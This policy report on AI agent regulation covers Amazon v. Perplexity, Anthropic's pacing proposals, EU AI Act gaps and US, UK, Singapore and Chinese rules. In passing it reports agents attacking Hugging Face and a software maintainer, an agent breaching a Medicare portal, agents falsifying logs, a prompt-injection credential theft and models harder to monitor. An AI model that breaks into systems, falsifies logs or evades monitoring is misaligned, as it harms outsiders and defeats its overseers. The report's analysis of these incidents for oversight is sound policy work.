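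Regulators also depend on developers for information. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only when OpenAI reported it. The ICO has had to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their recent tests of agents, according to TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026). Even a compulsory report may reveal little if the company chooses its contents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy Californian law and keeping another "for real". The accusation is harsh, because a company may have good reasons to separate its legal minimum from its wider policy, but it shows why a regulator would want to see more than documents.

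Finally, the competition that discourages companies from slowing down affects governments too. A country that restricts its developers may fear losing its lead to another. Governments within a country can also compete for authority. American states have led on AI regulation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the resulting argument in Washington over preemption, the use of federal law to override state rules.

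### Whether a new technology needs a new law

The law lags behind AI agents only where it should have changed, and many laws may not need to change because they prohibit a result, whatever tool produces it. Someone who uses an agent to commit fraud has still committed fraud, and a new statute about agents might add nothing except a second legal definition to dispute.

Legislators can also consider a new technology and decide not to regulate it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that American legislation has largely stalled and that Republicans have done little to restrict AI, following President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. Faster procedures in Congress would not have changed that policy, even if critics may think it reckless.

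This objection puts the burden of proof on people who claim the law has a gap, though it doesn't refute the pacing problem. They need to name a harm that existing rules fail to prevent or compensate, not just point out that a statute is old.

### The case for relying on existing law

The best argument for relying on existing law is that it already covers more than people expect. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed the terms. An American traveller whose agent books a non-refundable hotel room is therefore unlikely to avoid paying just because she never read the terms.

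British data protection law is similarly general. An ICO director said in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The ICO can also act without a new law. TLT reports that ten of the world's largest model developers promised to improve their data protection after the ICO examined the biggest providers.

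Even where existing law applies to agents, it may not be clear how to comply. Data protection law requires an organisation to have a purpose for using personal data and to explain that use to the people concerned. According to National Law Review, it is unclear how an organisation can do either when it may not know in advance what data an agent will collect. The ICO gives the example of an agent that looks through its user's contacts to send invitations, which involves the data of people who never chose to use the agent. Malcolm (2026), writing for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, acknowledges that such agents raise "novel questions" about how the law applies. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, more than a year after it shared its early views on agents. That is probably quicker than passing a new Act of Parliament, but until then businesses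 have to guess how to comply.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

A lawsuit over online shopping has tested how well an old statute fits agents. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a distinctive user-agent string, the short text that identifies a browser to a website, so Amazon couldn't use that text to recognise and block the assistant.

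Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorised computer access, and a similar California law. It accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' accounts and creating security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they don't look at advertising. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's agent had broken the law and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

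The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to agents. The court reasoned that Perplexity probably doesn't access Amazon's computers itself, because the user does so with Perplexity's tool. It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

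Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's agent can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for now. The appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, and Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* says the lawsuit will continue in the lower court.

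The case gives some support to people who trust existing law. The courts could apply an old statute, and an appeals ruling came nine months after Amazon sued, faster than Congress usually passes a law. But the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no broader principle about agents or their liability in other legal contexts, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*. The court considered only two statutes and only Amazon's chance of success, so Rijo (2026) goes too far in writing, in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, that websites now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar".

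The ruling may not work well for agents that are more autonomous. Comet's assistant can't operate independently and relies partly on the user's directions, so it is natural to say that the user accesses the store. Saying so would be less natural if the user had told an agent months ago to keep the kitchen stocked and hadn't looked at an order since. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customer directing them. The Act also requires intentional access, which would be hard to prove against a developer that didn't know where its agents were. A negligence claim might succeed, but only after somebody had suffered damage.

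### Rules written for agents

The best argument for special rules is that general laws are hard to enforce against an agent nobody can identify. Amazon wanted to exclude an agent that looked like an ordinary browser, and a rule requiring agents to identify themselves to websites would help. Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked, needed to know whose agent it was. Registration would help by linking each agent to a person or company, and a logging rule would preserve a record of what the agent did.

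The ICO has moved some way in this direction. According to the Legal 500, the ICO wants organisations to have a clear way to tell when an agent is operating, and suggests that they register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. The organisation would hold this register, so an outsider like Shambaugh might not be able to consult it. The ICO bases its suggestion on existing data protection law, so some rules for agents may not require new legislation.

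Opponents can reply that a website that can identify agents can also exclude them for selfish reasons. If Amazon could recognise every outside shopping agent, it could block competitors and leave customers with its own tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had similar worries about expanding the anti-hacking law and urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of it. A legislature could answer this by requiring agents to identify themselves and separately limiting a website's right to turn them away.

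Evasion is harder to deal with, because a user-agent string is only text that a criminal can fake, and someone running an agent from a home computer may never register. A law would also need to define "agent", which neither researchers nor companies have done consistently.

The case for logging and incident reports is stronger, because neither depends on every operator being honest. Large developers already keep logs, but METR found that agents can falsify them, so agents shouldn't control the only copy. Because logs can also contain personal data, a rule would need to limit who reads them and for how long. But the burden is modest, and whether the shift to agents is fast or slow, the reports would give legislators the early evidence that Collingridge thought they lacked.

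### Voluntary commitments and the pledge to pause

Companies can change their own policies much faster than a legislature can change the law. "Unfortunately, passing laws can take time", Amodei writes in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argues that companies should set standards together in the meantime. In September 2026 he promised outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices. OpenAI soon made the same promise. Amodei also believes that good practices spread through hiring. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies often then take an interest in it.

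A company can withdraw such promises as quickly as it makes them. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, added regular risk reports and safety roadmaps but dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

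Anthropic argues in its defence that if one careful company pauses, a less careful one may simply take the lead. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* recommends a similar exception in a proposal for company speed limits, but only where the competitor is "demonstrably less cautious". A condition based on the size of a company's lead would excuse it from pausing in many more cases. Amodei wrote in his November essay that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so by his own account a lead may seldom be large enough for the commitment to apply.

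Yet Anthropic has held back since it dropped the pledge. Besides the pauses it announced in August, it postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay, which Amodei called "very substantial" for a company in such a close race. Amodei said the time would go toward protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment with its developers' intentions. The Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

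This record supports voluntary measures as experiments, but not as guarantees. Customers and governments can't rely on a promise that disappears when competition makes it hard to keep, because that is when they most need it. Evaluators may also get less access than the companies offered. thezvi argues that their access isn't fully like an employee's, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei also says that nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution".

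### Slowing the technology down

If institutions can't speed up enough, the remaining option is to slow AI down. Amodei argued for this in his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown that a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody gave them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though he doesn't claim to have measured the risk.

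Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little from that year's weak models. He now believes that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. His plan starts with outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help where the law makes such cooperation difficult. The last step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

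AI company employees had made a more limited request in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that Amodei's essay links to. They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Someone could support making a slowdown possible without wanting one immediately. The AI Futures Project suggests that it may be good to start with US regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement.

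In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable" and instead sets out principles for a law. Under the most novel one, a company that trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News, and the authorities could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

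Suppose a company would otherwise produce a new generation every 180 days and could do nothing useful during the wait. A 60-to-90-day wait would then make each generation take a third to a half longer, and a 14-day wait about 8% longer. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. The rule would slow the feedback loop, but it wouldn't stop one improvement from leading to a larger one. Its main benefit would be to give people time to examine each model before the company used it to build another.

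Neither version would give a legislature much time. In June Amodei estimated that governments' early actions were at least a year behind AI's progress. One or two extra years might therefore let the law catch up, but only if legislators used them, and the slow institutions Marchant describes would be no faster afterwards. The proposal also depends heavily on the case for a fast shift. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations need decades to adapt, legislators will have time to regulate most uses of agents without slowing research. Slow adoption wouldn't help with accidents inside the laboratories, which happened before most businesses had adopted agents.

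### Objections to a slowdown

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The best version of his argument is that a slowdown in one country wouldn't remove the risk if another country carried on. The United States would lose its lead, and the most advanced systems would then belong to a government it couldn't regulate. Amodei accepts part of this, since he also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He and Trump mainly disagree about whether the American lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety. Amodei thinks it is, if the United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips.

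That condition makes an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and preserve American dominance. Amodei could reply that uncontrolled agents would harm both countries, but a government is unlikely to accept a plan that slows its own research and limits its supply of chips unless it fears those agents more than falling behind.

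Mark Zuckerberg made a different objection on 15 September, implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Holding back only faulty models would cause less delay than a general slowdown, but it works only if companies can tell which models are faulty. The incidents of 2026 give little reason to assume that they can, because several happened during testing, before any decision about release. Delaying a launch also doesn't prevent harm from a model that the company is already using in its own research.

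Amodei also has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, is one of the leading companies, and a limit on everybody's progress could help preserve its position. Alberto notes that some readers took the first essay for marketing ahead of the listing. Amodei's interest is a good reason to have an independent body set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary. Anthropic's rules would also bind Anthropic itself.

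Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton expects them to be more willing to pass an AI law but notes that the White House may be hostile. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even if they have followed every AI rule.

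## What current rules require of agents

Congress has not passed a general AI law, but the European Union adopted one, the AI Act, in 2024. It covers any company that sells an AI model or system in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* argues that the existing definitions are enough, because an agent is an AI system and normally contains a general-purpose AI model, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

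In *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission how it would regulate agents. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* says the Commission's initial answer left doubts about whether every agent counts as an AI system. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) think that most agents do, but object that the rules for AI systems suit agents badly.

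### Rules for models and rules for uses

The Act regulates a general-purpose model mainly by what it can do, and an AI system mainly by what people use it for. A model's provider must keep technical documentation and tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do. If the model is among the most capable, the Act treats it as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale. The provider must also test such a model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it falls into this group.

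A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties, and regulators presume that a company following it complies with the law. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. The Code requires providers of the most capable models to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which a model escapes effective human oversight. These providers must also test models with the tools and scaffolds that turn them into agents, which is the closest the Act's system comes to regulating agents directly.

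National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's four tiers of rules for AI systems. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, policing and access to essential services. Chatbots and deepfakes only have to be disclosed as AI, and most other uses carry few obligations. An agent that books travel would therefore have to tell people that it is an AI, but the strict duties would probably not apply to it.

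Sorting by use is harder for an agent, which may draft a letter in the morning and screen job applicants in the afternoon, than for a program with one purpose. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Providers would still classify most systems themselves, without a regulator's approval. In a 2023 study of 106 AI uses, which Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. That study predates both the final text of the Act and the draft guidelines, so the share may now be lower.

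### An agent that allocates housing assistance

Suppose a city council in the EU buys an agent to allocate its limited budget for housing assistance. The agent reads applications, looks up records, ranks the households and writes to them. A software company built it on one of the most capable general-purpose models. Since the agent decides who gets an essential public benefit, its use is high-risk, and the council, the software company and the model's developer all have duties.

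| Organisation | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model, inform the software company, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| Software company | Manage risks, check data, make the agent accurate and secure, design it for human oversight | December 2027 |
| Council | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, keep logs, assess the effect on fundamental rights | December 2027 |

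The council still has its duties even if the agent runs on somebody else's servers. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) describes Commission guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, which define a deployer by its responsibility for deciding to use a system and how to use it. This "does not necessarily require technical control". These rules already require the agent to disclose that it is an AI when it talks to applicants.

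Instead of using the software company, a council's staff could give a general office agent access to the applications and tell it to rank them. That could make the agent a high-risk system, and the council would then take on the provider's duties as well as its own. The agent's original provider would have to help with documents and testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers shouldn't adapt the agent for such work.

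Until December 2027 the council can run the agent without meeting any of the AI Act's high-risk duties. It would still have to obey other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which currently gives applicants more protection than the AI Act does. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and a refusal of housing assistance would probably qualify.

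### Five gaps

Gardhouse and colleagues examine how the Act addresses five problems with agents: unreliable performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. Two of these researchers summarise the results in a shorter article, which is also the source of the housing assistance example.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that accuracy presupposes a correct answer, while a council that must balance speed, equity and fraud prevention has no single correct way to divide its budget. The Act also requires consistency, but assessors usually measure this as variation in accuracy, so it has the same weakness. Robustness, or stable behaviour when conditions change, suits agents better, but the Act's examples, backup systems and fail-safes, would not help if an agent slowly began to favour applications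 that were quick to process.

The objection is right about the final ranking, but much of the agent's work has correct answers. The council could check whether the agent reads a household's income correctly, for example. It could also submit the same application fifty times and count how often the decision changed, which would measure consistency even if nobody agreed on the best decision. Technical standards could require both tests without any change to the Act.

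The second gap concerns misuse. An applicant might upload a landlord's letter with hidden text that instructs the agent to rank her first. Hidden instructions on a web page have already led Google's Antigravity agent to steal login details. The Act lists attacks that providers of high-risk systems must guard against, such as corrupted training data, but omits this kind, known as prompt injection. The same article also requires systems to resist any attempt by outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, which makes the omission less serious. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this wording is broad.

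Their stronger point is that safeguards usually check one request at a time, but an agent can cause harm through a long series of actions that each look innocent. Only the developers of the most capable models have to plan for misuse in any detail. They can decide who gets access to a model but have little influence over what a customer's agent does with it afterwards.

The privacy rules are written for a provider with a fixed set of data to check before it sells a system. The housing agent would gather most of its data while it worked. It might read a medical certificate to confirm that an applicant needed a ground-floor flat, then use the same certificate to predict whether she would fall behind with her rent. The council must assess such risks in advance, but it can't easily list data that the agent has yet to look for. Part of this gap is deliberate, since the Act leaves most privacy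 questions to the GDPR, which forbids many such reuses. But the Act doesn't make clear who should notice them. The organisations that can see the council's files have duties mostly before the agent starts work, and the model developer, whose duties last throughout the model's life, can't see those files.

As a public body, the council must assess which groups the agent might harm. A private company that uses an agent to hire staff doesn't have to, although recruitment is also a high-risk use. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the council must update its assessment if relevant elements change. This works for planned changes, such as opening the scheme to students, but if the agent's behaviour drifts, the council has to notice before it knows that an update is due. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027, so it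 could still ask for regular checks.

Gardhouse and colleagues also worry about who benefits from agents. An applicant with a good agent may submit a stronger application than a neighbour who can't afford one. The Act addresses this kind of inequality mainly through non-binding encouragement.

The last gap, in oversight, is probably the most serious. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it in a "safe state". The housing agent may have no such state. If it has wrongly refused a family and the money has gone to someone else, stopping the agent won't recover the money. The Act requires the council to appoint competent staff, monitor the agent and suspend it if a serious risk appears, but is unclear about whether the council must also put the provider's oversight measures into practice.

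A council could avoid most irreversible mistakes by having an official approve each refusal before the agent sends it. That would make the official an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, and the agent would save less time. The oversight rules are therefore workable for agents with limited autonomy but poorly suited to agents whose purpose is to act without approval.

### Fixes that don't need a new law

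To close the gaps for high-risk systems, Gardhouse and Oueslati recommend technical standards that explain how the requirements for accuracy, data management and human oversight apply to agents. For the most capable models, they recommend guidance on how far a developer must foresee its customers' agents, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, and who is responsible when several agents cause harm together.

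The Act's harmonised standards are late. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has published the first, EN 18286:2026, and that a provider that follows it can presume its quality management complies. The standard covers a company's internal procedures but doesn't specify how accurate a housing agent has to be or when a person must approve its decisions.

There has been some progress on guidance, though it has not given providers a rule to follow. On 16 November, members of the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents businesses and civil society, discussed agents as a possible topic for their advice. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with testing agents' safety.

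### From April 2021 to August 2028

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems will start to apply in December 2027, 80 months later. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every seven months, as in METR's trend, it would double about eleven times in that period, going from one minute to about 34 hours. This is only an illustration, because the trend comes mainly from software tasks and many duties, such as keeping logs, don't depend on the length of a task.

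The text has also changed since 2021. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, which is why the Act now covers the models behind agents. In July 2026 they amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the high-risk deadlines from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the December 2027 deadline covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and public services. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

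The official reasons for the delay were late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The law therefore fell behind here for administrative reasons, not because of a shortage of evidence about AI. The new dates are fixed and will apply even if the standards are unfinished.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. A bank with a credit-scoring agent could benefit from this exemption, but it might not last long if regulators decide that replacing the agent's underlying model counts as a significant change.

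### The first enforcement

The Commission has been able to fine AI model providers that break the rules since 2 August 2026, and on 29 August its AI Office sent its first formal demands for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers, and the AI Office can go on to run its own tests of a model.

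In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about this year's safety incidents. According to Uuk, it wants to know how many there were, how they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the worst of these incidents. It exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But providers of the most capable models must assess risks from "the development" of those models as well as from their use. The Commission could argue that a company whose test agents attack outsiders has not controlled those risks. If that argument failed, the Act would not cover some of the most serious damage agents are known to have done.

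Staffing limits what the Commission can check. The evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had wanted 100 in the unit that enforces the model rules. METR employs about 30 people and focuses almost entirely on the risks of agents. Recruitment is difficult because research engineers at METR earn $200,000 to $340,000, while a senior technical job at the AI Office pays $52,000 to $109,000, as estimated by Gardhouse and colleagues.

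Supervision can also be split between regulators. If the developer of a model also makes the agent, the AI Office supervises both. If a separate software company makes the agent, as in the housing example, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. If a fault arises from how the agent and model work together, each regulator could be left waiting for information from the other.

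### A European rule for shopping agents

The EU's first detailed rules for agents may come from consumer law. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which includes an article on software that makes contracts for consumers. Under its main requirement, as described in William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a traveller using a booking agent for the first time would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (for example, those above a certain price) or none, and could change her mind at any time.

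If a hotel paid the agent's provider for recommending it, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's approval, whatever setting she had chosen. She would also keep her normal consumer rights even if she let the agent act alone.

This proposal fits agents better than the AI Act's high-risk rules do, because it directly regulates the autonomy an agent is given. It lets the user choose how much autonomy to grant and requires approval only where the provider's interests may conflict with the user's. But it excludes financial services, and it can't prevent people from choosing full autonomy without thinking. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply only a year after that text entered into force.

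### The United States

The most prominent federal measure is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

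The accord may still have indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that misleads its customers. If a signatory advertised an outside audit that never took place, the FTC might have a case, though the offence would be the false claim, not the breach of the accord.

The FTC is investigating several leading AI developers, an official confirmed to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate investigation of OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. Such inquiries can obtain documents that companies would rather keep private, but they don't create duties for other developers unless they lead to a court case or an act of Congress.

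The states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

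The law defines such incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal injured nobody, so this law probably did not require the company to report that breach to California.

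New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too applies to large developers, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in both states' approach, because a law based on developer size avoids the difficulty of classifying each agent by its use. But a small company can build a dangerous agent on someone else's model and escape both laws.

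Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and has required them to tell workers when AI plays a part in such decisions. The law wasn't written for agents, but it covers an employer that lets one reject applicants. It applies however autonomous the agent is, because the test is whether the result is discriminatory.

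The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative covers security and how agents can identify themselves and prove what they have permission to do. This could help with disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity. NIST's standards are voluntary, but large customers can write them into contracts, which would bind suppliers without a new law.

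### Britain

Britain has no general AI law and relies on existing regulators. Four of them, covering competition, financial services, data protection and communications, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on possible developments, concludes that agents fall within the regulators' existing powers. A single shopping assistant could concern all four if it handled personal data, arranged credit, showed harmful content and steered customers towards one seller.

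Like the ICO, the paper says an agent's autonomy is no excuse for breaking the law. It recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for approval, and warns that pricing agents might learn to collude without being told to, which would be hard to prove under laws that require evidence of an agreement between companies. The regulators describe the paper as a basis for discussion, not policy, so ignoring its advice does not in itself break any rule.

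They published it in March 2026, when they thought most agents in use needed close supervision and handled only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. That view was already out of date for programming agents. In November they wrote to government ministers about personal agents. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the letter sets out what they expect of companies that sell these agents, including risk assessments and early contact with regulators.

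The ICO has done the most so far. Besides its call for evidence and planned guidance on agents, it is consulting on their use in online advertising. In that consultation, it finds that AI creates no new data protection duties but changes how companies must meet existing ones. For example, an advertiser may need to check a longer chain of suppliers when an agent decides which data to buy.

### Singapore and China

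Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations that use agents, whether they build or buy them, to limit an agent's tools and permissions, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, test the whole system before introducing it gradually, and tell users what the agent can do. The EU's rules largely leave these decisions to the council in the housing example. The framework is voluntary, so its influence will depend on whether companies find it useful or courts treat it as evidence of reasonable care.

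China's rules are binding but mostly concern what AI produces and how it interacts with users. Companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow content and security rules since August 2023 and label AI-generated material since September 2025. Rules for services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026.

These rules have already changed products. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing features before the deadline. "Agents" here largely means characters that people talk to, many of which would not meet the definition in the AI Agent Index. The episode is good evidence that Chinese rules can quickly change what companies offer, but we can learn little from it about how China would handle an agent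 that broke into a website.

### Where the rules bite and where they are missing

| Jurisdiction and measure | Binding? | Aimed at | Specific to agents? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, model rules | Yes | Model developers | No, but they cover agentic use | In force |
| EU: AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes | Agent providers and deployers | No | Pending: December 2027 and August 2028 |
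| EU: AI Act, disclosure rules | Yes | Agent providers and deployers | No | In force since August 2026 |
| EU: Digital Fairness Act | Yes, if adopted | Companies offering agents to consumers | Yes, in part | Proposed |
| US: White House accord | No | Six technology companies | No | Signed in September 2026 |
| US: NIST agent standards | No | Developers and deployers | Yes | In preparation |
| California: frontier AI law | Yes | Large model developers | No | In force since January 2026 |
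| New York: RAISE Act | Yes | Large model developers | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: Human Rights Act | Yes | Employers that use AI | No | In force since January 2026 |
| UK: existing law | Yes | Mainly deployers | No | In force; ICO guidance on agents due in spring 2027 |
| Singapore: agentic AI framework | No | Organisations that use agents | Yes | Published in January 2026 |
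| China: generative AI and human-like services | Yes | Service providers | No | In force |

Every measure in the table that is specific to agents is either voluntary or unfinished, but broader rules already apply to agents. A British company whose agent leaks customers' data, or an Illinois employer whose agent rejects older applicants, could face a penalty now. These rules can be enforced because they apply to an identifiable organisation and a familiar kind of harm.

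The EU's rules for AI models are in force but untested. A demand for information is an early step, and it matters more whether the Commission will act if the answers about this year's incidents are poor. California's law is in a similar position. Its reporting duty is clear, but it covers incidents so serious that regulators may have few cases to learn from.

The clearest omission concerns people harmed by an agent that neither they nor their suppliers use. When OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, Australia needed a prompt warning. The EU and California AI laws require developers to report certain incidents to regulators, but neither clearly requires a developer whose agent has entered someone else's system to warn the owner. Such a duty would be easy to write and would not depend on how fast agents improve.

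Current rules also have a gap for private individuals who run agents. The EU's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and the American state laws on frontier AI apply only to large developers. The anonymous operator whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh may therefore have had no duty under these laws to supervise it.

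## Who controls AI agents

A law about AI agents works only if it binds someone who can prevent the harm. For a conventional program, that is usually the company that wrote it or the person who runs it. An agent often depends on several companies, and control over it involves at least four questions: who can limit what it does, who can see what it is doing, who can stop it, and who is responsible for the result.

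### One hotel booking, five layers

Suppose a small firm lets its staff use an agent that works inside a web browser. An employee asks the agent to book a hotel room for a trade fair at no more than 150 euros a night. The company that makes the browser built the agent on another company's model, and the agent books through a travel website that has no contract with either company.

| Layer | Can set limits by | Can see | Can stop the agent by | Answers for |
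|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to refuse some requests, writing terms of use | The text that reaches the model | Closing the browser company's account | How the model behaves |
| Agent builder (browser company) | Choosing the agent's tools and when it asks permission | The log of the agent's steps | Switching off the service | How the product works |
| Deployer (the firm) | Capping the company card, blocking websites | Card statements and any logs the builder shares | Withdrawing staff access | Letting the agent act in its name |
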